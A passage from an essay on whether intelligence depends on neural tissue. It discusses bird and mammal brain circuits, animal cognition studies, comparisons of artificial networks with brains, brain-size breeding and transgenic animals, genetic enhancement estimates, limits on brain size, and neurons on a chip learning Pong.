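The evidence shows that quantity matters within neural tissue. Both the software view and the practical-dependence view predict this, so better counts would do little to decide between them. If Mortensen and colleagues were right about pilot whales, the link between neuron number and ability would be weaker than most researchers now think, but that would be an equal problem for both views.

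Chirimuuta thinks that the brain's abilities depend on the chemistry in and around neurons. Every extra neuron brings more of that chemistry, so comparing animals can't separate the effect of having more neurons from the effect of having more neural chemistry. The counts are some evidence against a cruder idea, which she doesn't hold, that intelligence depends simply on the amount of living, chemically active tissue. The minke whale's cortex has 133 billion non-neuronal cells, compared with 85 billion in an entire human brain, and nobody has reported that minke whales are more intelligent than people.

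Interference, curve fitting and averaging work the same way whatever the units are made of. If they explain why more neurons help, more artificial units should help too. This has to be tested on artificial networks, because all animals think with neurons.

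## Similar abilities in differently built brains and networks

More neurons seem to help an animal solve problems, but the neurons might also need to be arranged in a particular way. If multiple realization holds for intelligence, some animals should have similar abilities even though their brains are arranged differently. Birds and mammals are the best-studied case, because their last common ancestor lived about 320 million years ago and their forebrains look very different.

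### The layered cortex and the bird pallium

Most of the mammalian cortex is neocortex, a sheet of six layers in which neurons also connect in vertical columns. A bird's pallium consists mostly of clusters of neurons (nuclei) without obvious layers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), neuroanatomists a century ago took this as a sign that most bird behaviour was reflex. In the 1960s Harvey Karten traced the connections in pigeon brains and found that one region of the pallium, the dorsal ventricular ridge, has circuits much like those of the neocortex.

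Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (2025), describe three kinds of neuron in this circuit:

1. Receivers take in signals from the thalamus, a relay for the senses deep in the brain.
2. Integrators combine what the receivers pass on.
3. Output neurons send the result out of the cortex or pallium, for example to the brainstem.

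In a mouse, these neurons mostly lie in different layers of the same patch of cortex, while in a chick they lie in separate nuclei of the dorsal ventricular ridge.

The contrast between layers and clusters is less sharp than it looks. Stacho, Herold and colleagues (2020), in *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain*, used polarised light to map nerve fibres. They found column-like circuits repeated across the sensory areas of the bird pallium, with other fibres crossing them much as layers do. The associative and motor areas lack this pattern, including an associative area in the caudal nidopallium that researchers often compare with the mammalian prefrontal cortex. Bird and mammal brains may therefore differ most in the areas most important for planning.

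### Did the circuit evolve twice?

Karten concluded in 1969 that birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from their common ancestor. Decades later the anatomist Luis Puelles compared embryos and found that the neocortex and the dorsal ventricular ridge grow from different parts of the pallium. He concluded that the two structures had evolved separately. In February 2025 *Science* published three papers relevant to this dispute.

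Rueda-Alaña and colleagues injected embryos with a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA, to tell when each neuron formed. The receivers form first in the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge, but in the mouse other neurons form before them. The mouse circuit grows from the dorsal part of the embryonic pallium, where a single stem cell can produce every type of neuron in the circuit. The chick circuit grows from the ventral part, which in a mouse mostly produces areas for emotion and smell, and it needs stem cells from at least two places. Geckos have one circuit that develops in the mammalian order and another that develops in the bird order.

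The argument for separate evolution assumes that a circuit inherited from a common ancestor would still develop as it did in that ancestor. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues had some support for this, because the same technique showed that the cerebellum develops in nearly the same order across species. But evolution might have kept a circuit while changing how embryos build it. The team thinks this is unlikely, though it accepts that its method "cannot definitively rule out homology", meaning descent from a shared ancestral circuit.

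Excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, have mostly diverged between chick and mouse, while inhibitory neurons, which make them less likely to fire, are very similar. In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues at Heidelberg compared cells from chickens, mice and reptiles and found the same contrast. They also found that neurons from two separate regions of the chicken pallium become more alike late in development.

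In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and colleagues used artificial neural networks to compare enhancers, stretches of DNA that control when genes are active. Some excitatory neurons in the bird pallium have enhancer patterns resembling those of neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex. Birds and mammals therefore probably inherited some of the genetic controls for these neurons from a common ancestor, which qualifies the case for separate evolution.

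Experts still disagree about whether Puelles or Karten was right. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was, while Onur Güntürkün, one of Stacho's co-authors, thought the results fitted Karten better. Ruhr University Bochum's *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the bird brain* had presented the 2020 findings as a sign that birds and mammals both use a modified version of an ancestral circuit.

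Whether birds and mammals inherited the circuit or evolved it separately affects how much the comparison supports multiple realization. If they inherited it, they are partly two versions of one solution. If they evolved it separately, different cells can produce the same wiring, but evolution arriving at similar wiring twice suggests that the wiring matters. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Rueda-Alaña's co-author Marco Grillo compares the circuits with the wings of birds and bats, which evolved separately but both have to push against air. Tosches likewise thinks there are only a few ways to build an intelligent vertebrate brain. A supporter of software can accept this, since engineers can copy a wiring pattern into an artificial network.

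### What crows and parrots can do

Similar circuits would be a poor guide to similar abilities without evidence from behaviour. In one test, the experimenter hides a treat in one cup of each of two pairs, then shows that one of the four cups is empty. An animal that reasons by elimination should choose the other cup in that pair, which must hold a treat, over either cup in the other pair, which has a 50% chance of holding one. Irene Pepperberg and colleagues reported in 2019 that a grey parrot named Griffin passed a version of this test. *Challenges and new opportunities in deciphering the meaning of corvid call sequences* lists this kind of inference among the abilities that researchers have found in both parrots and primates.

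Crows may do better than monkeys at some tasks. *Crows recognize geometric regularity* reports that crows learned to peck the odd one out among six shapes. With four-sided shapes, they found the odd one more easily if the shapes had right angles, parallel sides or symmetry. People show the same pattern, but non-human primates did not in earlier tests with shapes. The difference could come from the training or the display, since nobody has given a large number of crows and monkeys exactly the same test.

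In 2022 Diana Liao and colleagues reported that crows could peck brackets in a nested order, such as ( [ ] ), and took this as a sign of recursion, the ability to put one structure inside another of the same kind. *Sequences and animal intelligence* gives a simpler explanation, that the crows could have done this by association. The closing brackets had a border around them, so the crows could learn not to start with those. Training had taught them which closing bracket follows each opening one, so they could choose the third peck. They had also learned not to peck a symbol twice, so only one symbol was left for the fourth.

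This explanation covers one experiment and does not show that crows are unintelligent. *NSF Workshop Report* lists better-established abilities, including making tools and learning from other crows. But the explanation is a reason to compare animals on many tasks at once.

### The AI Impacts survey

Tegan McCaslin attempted a broader comparison in *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019), published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. McCaslin paired two primate species with two bird species that have similar whole-brain neuron counts. The squirrel monkey has 3.2 billion neurons and the blue-and-yellow macaw 3.1 billion, while the owl monkey has 1.5 billion and the grey parrot 1.6 billion. If the arrangement of neurons matters a great deal, either the birds or the primates should do clearly better at the same neuron count.

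The survey had four main steps:

1. McCaslin searched journals for observations of each animal and its close relatives in the wild, leaving out anything that involved training or contact with people.
2. McCaslin summarised the behaviour by category and removed, where possible, details that would identify an animal as a bird or a primate.
3. A pilot group of 12 online workers and a panel of six people, including McCaslin, rated the "cognitive complexity" of the behaviour in eight categories.
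4. A further 104 online workers rated a shorter version with four categories. McCaslin analysed the answers of the 77 who had understood the instructions well enough. These 77 and the panel of six add up to the 83 participants in the survey's headline.

The table gives the differences in average rating among the 77 workers. An asterisk marks a difference so large that chance alone would produce it less than once in a hundred times.

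| Behaviour | Squirrel monkey minus macaw | Owl monkey minus grey parrot | Squirrel monkey minus owl monkey | Macaw minus grey parrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.1 | Neither used tools | 3.7* | 3.6* |
| Navigation and shelter | 1.0* | 1.0* | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Social life | −0.8 | −0.9* | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Care of young | 0.1 | No data | No data | −0.4 |

Participants rated the primates higher on navigation and shelter and the birds higher on social life, so neither group was better overall. They considered tool use the best evidence of intelligence. When McCaslin weighted the categories by importance, the two animals with more neurons scored higher. McCaslin concluded that the survey "weakly supports" the idea that birds and primates with similar numbers of neurons have similar abilities.

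The advantage of the larger-brained animals depends entirely on tool use, the only category in which the squirrel monkey or the macaw scored significantly higher than its smaller-brained counterpart. The tool-use result is fragile because McCaslin found no reports of wild owl monkeys or grey parrots using tools and counted them as non-users. Grey parrots do use tools in captivity, and scientists have studied wild owl monkeys and grey parrots less than wild squirrel monkeys.

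McCaslin lists other weaknesses. Much of the grey parrot material came from two sources by one author. Ornithologists and primatologists record different things, so the descriptions may exaggerate the differences between birds and primates. The raters were not experts, and nobody had checked whether such ratings agree with laboratory tests of animals. Four kinds of animal are too few to establish a rule.

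The animals were matched by total neurons, but the macaw has more neurons in its pallium than the squirrel monkey has in its cortex. If those neurons are the ones that matter for ability, the macaw should have done better. It did not, though the survey is too noisy to tell whether that is meaningful.

In the Slate Star Codex post *Neurons And Intelligence*, Scott Alexander read the survey results more strongly, as suggesting that the different organisation of bird and mammal brains "doesn't matter much". But the ratings rule out, at most, a very large advantage for one layout over the other.

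### An octopus and a honeybee

Birds and primates share many structures outside the cortex and pallium, and these might be essential in both. Octopuses have none of these structures. They have about 500 million neurons, most of them in their arms. In 2016 Jonas Richter, Binyamin Hochner and Michael Kuba gave seven octopuses an L-shaped container of food behind a partition with a tight hole. An octopus had to pull the container and then turn or push it to get it through. Once an animal had learned this, the experimenters changed the container's starting position, then replaced the clear partition with an opaque one, and finally varied the starting position at random. Each change slowed the octopuses down at first, but all seven learned every version. This is evidence of flexible problem solving, though it doesn't show that they understood why the container got stuck.

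A honeybee has only about a million neurons. Scarlett Howard and colleagues (2018) trained bees to choose whichever of two cards had fewer shapes on it, with sugar water as a reward and a bitter liquid as a penalty. The training cards had between one and four shapes. When the bees saw a blank card, they chose it over cards with shapes more often than chance, as if they treated nothing as less than one. Bees trained to choose the larger number did not prefer the blank card, so the bees were not simply attracted to blankness. However, in 2021 HaDi MaBouDi and colleagues argued that bees in such experiments may respond to how finely patterned a card is, which usually changes with the number of shapes.

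These animals are strong evidence against the idea that intelligence needs a six-layered cortex. But they all have neurons, and bees, octopuses and people use many of the same neurotransmitters. Evidence against Chirimuuta's view would therefore have to come from a system without living cells.

### How researchers compare artificial networks with brains

Artificial networks trained to recognise pictures or predict words are the only case in which similar abilities appear in something other than living tissue. Researchers have two common ways of measuring how closely such a network resembles a brain.

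One is to predict brain activity from the network. Suppose a monkey and a network both receive 1,000 pictures. For each recorded neuron, researchers use 800 of the pictures to find the weights a₁, a₂, … aₙ that make this approximation as close as possible:

r ≈ a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Here r is the neuron's response to a picture and each u is the activity of one unit in the network. They then use the same weights to predict the neuron's responses to the other 200 pictures. A neuron's response to the same picture varies slightly each time, so no model could predict it perfectly. If repeated recordings show that 80% of the variation is predictable and the network predicts 40%, its score is 40/80, or 50%.

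The other method, representational similarity analysis, measures how much the responses to each pair of stimuli differ, in the brain and in the network, and compares the two sets of differences. Suppose a brain's responses to a cat and a dog differ by 0.2, and its responses to a lorry differ from both by about 0.9. If the network also responds similarly to the cat and the dog but very differently to the lorry, the two are similar by this measure, even if no unit in the network matches any particular neuron.

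In 2014 Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues compared many networks with recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. Networks better at recognising objects also predicted the neurons' responses better, although nobody had trained them on brain data. The best accounted for about half of the predictable variation in the inferior temporal cortex, an area important for recognising objects. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with the brain activity of people reading or listening. The best accounted for nearly all of the predictable variation in some of the recordings, and models better at guessing the next word tended to predict brain activity better.

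Two studies from 2025 extended these results and found a limit to them. Adrien Doerig, Tim Kietzmann and colleagues gave a language model written captions of photographs, and its internal activity predicted how people's high-level visual areas had responded to the photographs themselves. Abdulkadir Gokce and Schrimpf compared more than 600 vision models. As the models and their training sets grew, their behaviour kept becoming more like that of primates, but their match with recorded neurons levelled off. This suggests that larger networks can acquire more of the ability without becoming much more like the brain.

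### What the resemblance is worth

Piccinini takes the resemblance as support for medium independence. In a 2024 passage that Chirimuuta quotes, Neal Anderson and Piccinini wrote that artificial networks can carry out "the same or similar enough computations" as the brain, so that each can help explain the other. If the computations were tied to living tissue, it would be surprising for a network trained only to label pictures to develop activity that predicts how a monkey's neurons respond.

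Chirimuuta replies that such networks reproduce only a few of the abilities of the brain areas they model. She also quotes a warning from Piccinini's own 2020 work that a sufficiently general description may fit many different mechanisms "only trivially". A lamp and a firefly both give off light, but we learn little from this about how either works. A shared pattern of responses to cats, dogs and lorries may be similarly uninformative, depending on how closely the network matches the brain when researchers test finer details.

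Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023) that the usual measures do not test such details. In ordinary photographs, shape and texture vary together, so a network that recognises an elephant by its wrinkled skin can predict the activity of a brain that recognises it by its outline. Bowers and colleagues want experiments that change one feature at a time, and say that current networks explain very few of the findings from such experiments on people. In one such experiment, reported in 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues gave a picture of a cat the texture of elephant skin. People saw a cat, while standard networks mostly classified the picture by its texture.

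Language models face a similar criticism. In 2024, Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues re-examined recordings that Schrimpf's team had used. Brain signals drift slowly, so neighbouring sentences in a passage produce similar activity. When researchers divide the sentences at random, neighbours end up in both the fitting set and the test set. With this division, a model based only on which sentences were close together in time, with no information about language, predicted the activity better than the language models did. With a fairer division, the length and position of a sentence accounted for all the activity that an untrained language model had predicted.

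These criticisms weaken the claim that the networks work as brains do. They do not account for every match, and networks that perform better have still often predicted brain activity better. But a high score is weak evidence for medium independence until researchers have ruled out such shortcuts.

The criticisms weaken the software view less, because general intelligence does not require resemblance to a brain. A network that recognises objects by different features from those people use is a poor model of human vision but a good example of multiple realization. However, the example covers only a narrow ability, and only the pictures the network recognises correctly. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained to rely more on shape also coped better with distorted pictures, so the way a system solves familiar problems can affect how well it handles unfamiliar ones.

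## Engineering intelligence in living tissue

Comparing species cannot fully separate the effect of the brain from the effects of other differences between the animals. Experimenters can get closer by changing the brain of one species and leaving the rest of the animal largely unchanged. They have bred animals for larger brains, given them human genes and human cells, and grown neurons outside the body. Their results are also relevant to Chirimuuta's proposed route to a human-like machine, building it from living tissue.

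### Breeding fish for bigger brains

Guppies are small freshwater fish that breed quickly. In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) divided descendants of wild guppies from Trinidad into three stocks. From each stock they bred one line for large brains relative to body size and another for small brains. After two generations, brains were about 9% larger in the large-brained lines than in the small-brained lines. By the fifth generation the gap was 15.4%, and the large-brained fish had 11.9% more neurons, according to Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020) in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*.

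The first test measured number learning. The researchers put a card with two symbols at one side of a tank and a card with four at the other, and always gave food beside the same number. Then they showed the cards without food and noted which one each fish swam to first. Large-brained females chose correctly more often than small-brained ones. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe suggested that the small-brained fish might have eaten less during training, or that the large-brained fish might have preferred one of the cards. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal and colleagues replied that all the fish ate every day, because the training food was their only food. They had also tested untrained fish from the same lines and found no significant difference in preference between large- and small-brained fish.

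Larger brains did not help every fish or every ability. Scientific American reported that they did not improve males' performance on the number test. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) later used females instead of food as the reward. In *A larger brain confers a benefit*, they found that large-brained males learned their way through a maze faster than small-brained ones.

Boussard and colleagues gave 96 females a harder test. Each fish learned that food lay under a red disc and not a yellow one, or the reverse. The researchers switched the colours after every 30 trials, ten times in all. The large-brained fish learned faster within each round. They also seemed to remember better, since after a two-day break they more often chose the colour that had been right before the switch. A fish that had grasped the general rule, that the colours keep changing places, would have made fewer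 mistakes with each switch, but both groups got worse. On the last day of the tenth round the small-brained fish were right 63% of the time and the large-brained fish 68%, when guessing would give 50%. The extra neurons helped with learning and memory, but they did not produce the ability to apply a lesson to a new situation, which is closer to general intelligence.

The larger brains also had drawbacks. Guts were 20% smaller in large-brained males and 8% smaller in large-brained females, and the large-brained fish had 19% fewer offspring. In *Selection for brain size impairs innate, but not adaptive immune responses*, Kotrschal, Kolm and Penn (2016) found that large-brained fish had a weaker first line of defence against foreign tissue. In *Large brains, short life* (2019), Kotrschal and colleagues kept 60 fish in separate tanks with plenty of food and no predators. The small-brained fish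 lived for 1,274 days on average and the large-brained for 1,044.

These comparisons are all between lines that the researchers bred in opposite directions, so they do not show how either line compares with ordinary guppies. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped develop the theory that large brains evolve at the expense of guts, told National Geographic that she was wary of extending the result beyond guppies and wanted to see the same work in mammals.

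### Human genes and human cells in other animals

Breeding works on the variation a species already has. Genetic engineers can instead add DNA from another species, and several teams have added sequences that changed during human evolution.

The gene ARHGAP11B, found only in humans, makes certain progenitor cells, the dividing cells that produce neurons in an embryo, multiply more. When researchers switched it on in mouse embryos, the normally smooth cortex folded in half of the cases, according to *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly*. In 2020 Michael Heide, Wieland Huttner and colleagues put the gene into marmosets, which are small monkeys, along with the stretch of human DNA that controls when it is active. The fetuses developed a larger, folded cortex with more neurons in its upper layers. The team examined them about 100 days into pregnancy and let none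 be born, because it could not foresee how the gene would affect a monkey after birth, so nobody knows whether a marmoset with this gene would be more intelligent. *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* reports that in mice with the gene, the larger cortex lasted into adulthood and cognitive abilities were better.

*Transgenic rhesus monkeys carrying the human MCPH1 gene copies show human-like neoteny* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2019) describes 11 macaques produced in Kunming, China, with copies of the human version of MCPH1, a gene that affects brain growth. Their brains were no larger than those of other macaques but matured more slowly, as human brains do. Biologists call this retention of youthful features neoteny. In a memory test, each monkey saw a picture, waited, and then had to pick the same picture from several. The altered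 monkeys remembered better and reacted faster than ordinary ones. MIT Technology Review reported that only five of the 11 survived to take part in the tests, and that they carried between two and nine copies of the gene. With so few animals, one or two unusually able monkeys could account for much of the difference.

The same laboratory later gave macaques another human gene, SRGAP2C. In *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys*, Meng, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that the monkeys' brains developed more slowly and had altered connections, and that the monkeys were better at planning movements.

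Other researchers have changed enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase the activity of genes. One enhancer, HARE5, acts on a gene involved in brain growth, and its human version differs from the chimpanzee version at only a few positions. In 2015 Debra Silver's group at Duke University reported that mouse embryos with the human version had brains about 12% larger than embryos with the chimpanzee version. In 2025 the group replaced the mouse's own version with the human one, and the adult mice had a cortex about 6.5% larger, with more neurons. Recordings of brain activity also showed that different areas of the cortex worked more independently, but neither this nor the increase in size is a measure of learning.

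Without changing the animals' genes, Xiaoning Han, Maiken Nedergaard, Steven Goldman and colleagues (2013) injected newborn mice with human cells that develop into glia. The mice's immune systems could not reject the cells, and human glia spread through much of the forebrain. As adults, these mice learned faster than ordinary mice to fear a sound that came before an electric shock, made fewer errors in a maze, and were better at noticing that an object had moved. Mice that received glia from other mice did not improve.

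| Change | Animal | Effect on the brain | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARHGAP11B | Marmoset fetuses | Larger, folded cortex | Not tested |
| ARHGAP11B | Mice | Larger cortex | Better cognitive abilities |
| MCPH1 | Macaques | Slower maturation, no increase in size | Better short-term memory |
| SRGAP2C | Macaques | Slower maturation, altered connections | Better planning of movements |
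| Human HARE5 switch | Mice | Larger cortex, more neurons | Learning not tested |
| Human glial cells | Mice | Human glia throughout the forebrain | Faster learning in several tests |

The glia experiment is the most relevant to Chirimuuta's view. If changing the glia improves learning, a model that includes only spikes leaves out something that affects learning, though simulating it may still take little computation.

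None of these animals came close to human abilities. That is unsurprising, because human and chimpanzee DNA differs at roughly one position in a hundred, or tens of millions of positions, and each experiment changed very little of the genome.

### A hundred standard deviations

The physicist Stephen Hsu thinks that changing many positions in the genome at once could raise intelligence enormously. Places in the genome where people differ are called variants, and he assumes that each variant that affects intelligence adds or subtracts a small fixed amount. In an essay for Nautilus, he wrote that improving all of these variants together would add "very roughly, about 100 standard deviations", or an IQ of over 1,000. A standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, is 15 points on an IQ test.

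Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, gets this number as follows:

1. About N = 10,000 variants affect intelligence, each by a small and roughly equal amount.
2. The number of favourable variants a person has varies by chance, like the number of heads in many coin tosses. Its standard deviation is roughly √N, or 100 variants.
3. So a person who is one standard deviation above average in intelligence has about 100 more favourable variants than the average person. Someone like the mathematician John von Neumann, at perhaps six standard deviations, has about 600 more.
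4. A person with all 10,000 would be about 10,000/100 = 100 standard deviations above average.

The fourth step leaves something out. The average person already has most of the favourable variants, because unfavourable ones are rare. Hsu's own example supposes that each unfavourable variant has a frequency p of 0.1, so the average person has 9,000 favourable variants and 1,000 unfavourable ones. The standard deviation is then about √(pN) = √1,000 ≈ 32 variants, and the largest possible gain is:

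1,000 / 32 ≈ 32 standard deviations

Hsu says he dropped p for simplicity, but including it here cuts the answer by two thirds. A gain of 32 standard deviations would still put someone far beyond anyone who has ever lived.

The number of variants is also uncertain. Hsu estimated it by measuring how the number of genetic differences between two people rose with their difference in ability. He found about 40 extra differences per standard deviation. But pairs of people in his sample differed at about 261,000 places, give or take 1,500, and he calculated that the random error in his method was between 50 and 100 differences, which is larger than the effect he found. He therefore treats 10,000 variants as closer to an upper limit than a measurement. Fewer variants would mean a smaller possible gain.

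A more serious objection is that effects may not add up. Hsu has a good argument that they nearly do among ordinary people. If two variants matter only in combination and each is rare, few people have both, so the combination explains little of the variation between people. Twins and siblings also resemble each other roughly in proportion to the genes they share, as expected if effects add. However, this evidence comes from people with, in his example, about 900 to 1,100 unfavourable variants. The calculation assumes that effects keep adding in the same way down to zero, far outside that range.

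Hsu answers with examples from plant and animal breeding. Over more than 100 generations, maize breeders produced two lines whose oil content differs by 32 times the original standard deviation. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, and farm chickens lay nearly one a day. Breeding did take these traits far beyond their original range, but it worked in small steps, and breeders discarded the plants and animals that failed along the way. Oil content is also a much simpler trait than intelligence, because a seed can contain more oil without the oil having to work together with anything.

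Genes also affect several traits at once. Farm hens often suffer broken bones, partly because so much of their calcium goes into eggshells, and the large-brained guppies had smaller guts and shorter lives. In people, variants associated with higher intelligence test scores are slightly more common among those with autism. Changing thousands of variants to maximise one trait could have many unintended effects.

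Finally, researchers know little about which variants matter. Hsu expected that data from about a million people would let researchers predict cognitive ability from DNA, probably by the mid-2020s. In 2018, Jeanne Savage, Danielle Posthuma and colleagues published a study of about 270,000 people, which produced a DNA-based score that explained only about 5% of the differences in intelligence between people. Scores have improved since then, partly with data on how long people stay in education, but they still explain a small share. Nobody has yet collected both DNA and intelligence test results from the million people Hsu had in mind.

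### Choosing among embryos

Selecting an embryo is less ambitious than redesigning a genome, because it relies on variants that the parents already have. A couple having fertility treatment may produce several embryos, and a clinic can read the DNA of each and transfer the one with the highest predicted score.

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom calculated how much embryo selection could raise intelligence if the prediction were perfect. They took the standard deviation among embryos of the same couple to be 7.5 IQ points. This figure follows from the variance in the whole population, which is the standard deviation squared, or 15² = 225. If genes with simple additive effects account for half of the variance, their share is 112.5. Half of that lies between siblings, since siblings share about half of their parents' variation. That leaves 56.25, whose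 square root is 7.5.

The gain is then 7.5 multiplied by how far the best embryo is likely to be above the average one, measured in standard deviations:

| Embryos to choose from | Expected lead of the best, in standard deviations | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 |

Choosing the best of 100 embryos instead of the best of 10 adds only about seven IQ points, because extremely high scores are rare. Shulman and Bostrom therefore considered repeating the process. If scientists could turn an embryo's stem cells into eggs and sperm, they could combine these to make new embryos, choose the best, and start again without waiting for a child to grow up. Ten rounds of choosing one embryo in ten might add up to 130 points, though Shulman and Bostrom expected the gains to shrink in later rounds. Scientists have made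 working eggs and sperm from mouse stem cells, but not from human ones.

Real predictions are far from perfect. Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues (2019) used the genetic scores available at the time and estimated that the best-scoring of ten embryos would average only about 2.5 IQ points above the mean. They also found that in most of 28 large families with adult children, the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest, although height is easier to predict than intelligence.

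Companies now promise more than this. In 2024 The Guardian reported that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, was telling prospective customers to expect a gain of more than six IQ points from selecting among ten embryos. Better polygenic scores could make that possible, but no one can check the gain directly until the children are old enough to take tests. Many couples also have far fewer than ten viable embryos.

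### Editing embryos

Selection can only pick from variants the parents carry, whereas editing could in principle add any variant. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A court sentenced him to three years in prison.

Interest in embryo editing revived in 2025. In *Nature*, Peter Visscher and colleagues calculated that changing about ten well-chosen variants could greatly reduce a person's risk of diseases such as Alzheimer's and diabetes. Two American companies, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, said they would study embryo editing as a way to prevent inherited disease, and Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million. In May 2025, three associations of researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a worldwide ten-year ban on using edited embryos to start a pregnancy.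 Congress has used every annual budget since 2015 to bar the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of embryo editing, so in 2026 companies in the United States can do laboratory research but cannot legally try to produce a child from an edited embryo.

Disease is a much easier target than intelligence because some diseases depend heavily on one or a few genes. Hsu estimates that raising intelligence by one standard deviation would take about 40 correct edits. Each edit carries some risk of altering the wrong place or changing only some of the embryo's cells, and these risks add up. Studies that link variants to intelligence also usually find DNA near the variant that has the effect, rather than the variant itself. That nearby DNA is good enough for prediction, but editing it would not change intelligence.

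### How large could a brain get?

Even if none of these difficulties existed and engineers could give an animal or a person as many neurons as they liked, longer wiring would soon reduce the benefit. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* explains that as brains grow, the connections between neurons get longer, so signals take longer to arrive. A thicker axon carries signals faster, but doubling its width raises the speed by only about 40% and doubles the energy it uses.

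If a brain were twice as wide, its axons would have to be twice as long, and signals would have to travel twice as fast to arrive on time. Doubling the width of a bare axon speeds up its signals by only about 40%, so doubling their speed takes an axon about four times as wide. Such an axon uses four times as much energy per millimetre and is twice as long, so each connection uses about eight times as much energy. Axons wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation, gain speed more easily, but they also take up space. Large brains reduce these demands by dividing the cortex into specialised areas and limiting the number of long connections between them, which leaves the areas less well connected. Brain-imaging studies have found that people with more direct connections between areas tend to do better on tests of intelligence and working memory.

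Making neurons smaller would shorten the wiring, but noise sets a limit. A neuron produces a spike by opening ion channels, tiny pores in its membrane, and heat also makes these open at random. A thick axon has so many channels that one stray opening doesn't matter. Simon Laughlin and colleagues calculated that in axons narrower than about 150 to 200 nanometres, a single stray opening can set off a spike. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already produce about six false spikes a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

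Heat is less of an obstacle to larger brains than one might expect. The human brain produces about 17 watts of heat, and about 750 millilitres of blood flow through it every minute. Warming that flow by one degree Celsius takes about 47 watts, so the blood leaves only about 0.4 degrees warmer than it arrived. A larger brain would need more blood, but large animals have larger hearts. In 2009 the neuroscientist Jan Karbowski calculated that axons in mammals' brains are at least ten times thicker than the width below which overheating would become a problem.

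Laughlin expects these effects to cause diminishing returns as a brain gets more resources, rather than a firm ceiling. This makes Hsu's straight-line extrapolation less plausible, since some of his 10,000 variants presumably add neurons or speed up signals. But it does not rule out a considerable improvement on present human brains, because nobody has shown that their 86 billion neurons are arranged in close to the best way.

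Tissue in a tank would escape some of these limits, because it would not have to fit through a birth canal or live on the calories that an animal can find. The delays and the noise would remain, because they come from the neurons themselves. Very small transistors are also noisy, but engineers can switch to a different technology, whereas a neuron is limited to the proteins that evolution produced.

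### Neurons that play Pong

The simplest way to build with living tissue is to grow neurons on a chip. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, did this at the Australian company Cortical Labs. They placed between 800,000 and a million cortical cells, either from mouse embryos or grown from human stem cells, on a chip covered in electrodes. They then connected the chip to a version of Pong, the early video game in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. The game worked like this:

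1. Eight electrodes delivered pulses that depended on the ball's position. The choice of electrode represented its height, and the rate, between 4 and 40 pulses a second, represented its distance from the paddle.
2. A computer measured activity in two other regions of the chip. Activity in one moved the paddle up, and activity in the other moved it down.
3. When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same short burst of pulses.
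4. When it missed, the cells received four seconds of random stimulation, and the ball started again in a random direction.

A neuron in a dish has no hunger or pleasure, so the researchers needed another kind of reward. They based it on the free energy principle, which Seth also uses. If neurons tend to change their activity in ways that make their input more predictable, random stimulation after a miss should push them towards hitting the ball.

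Kagan and colleagues measured learning by average rally length, the number of hits before a miss. They compared the first five minutes of each 20-minute session with the remaining 15. They ran 399 sessions, 101 with mouse cells and 138 with human cells. The rest were controls, which used chips with no cells, cells that controlled the paddle but received no information about the ball, or a computer that moved the paddle at random. Only the cells that received information about the ball improved, and by the end they did better than every control. The computer moved its paddle more than any culture did but did not improve, so extra movement alone does not explain the cells' success.

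A second experiment, with 486 sessions, tested whether the feedback mattered. Some cultures received the usual feedback, some received silence after a miss, and some received no feedback, so the ball kept bouncing after a miss. Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved over time. This is the best evidence in the paper that the cells learned from the consequences of their activity.

The learning was modest. The researchers counted any rally of more than three hits as long. The human cells started out worse than the controls, so part of their improvement was a recovery from a bad start. The 239 sessions with cells playing the game came from only 20 cultures, nine of mouse cells and 11 of human cells. Sessions with the same culture are not fully independent, so they provide weaker evidence than 239 separate cultures would. The cultures also did not reliably keep what they learned, and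 appeared to start afresh in each session.

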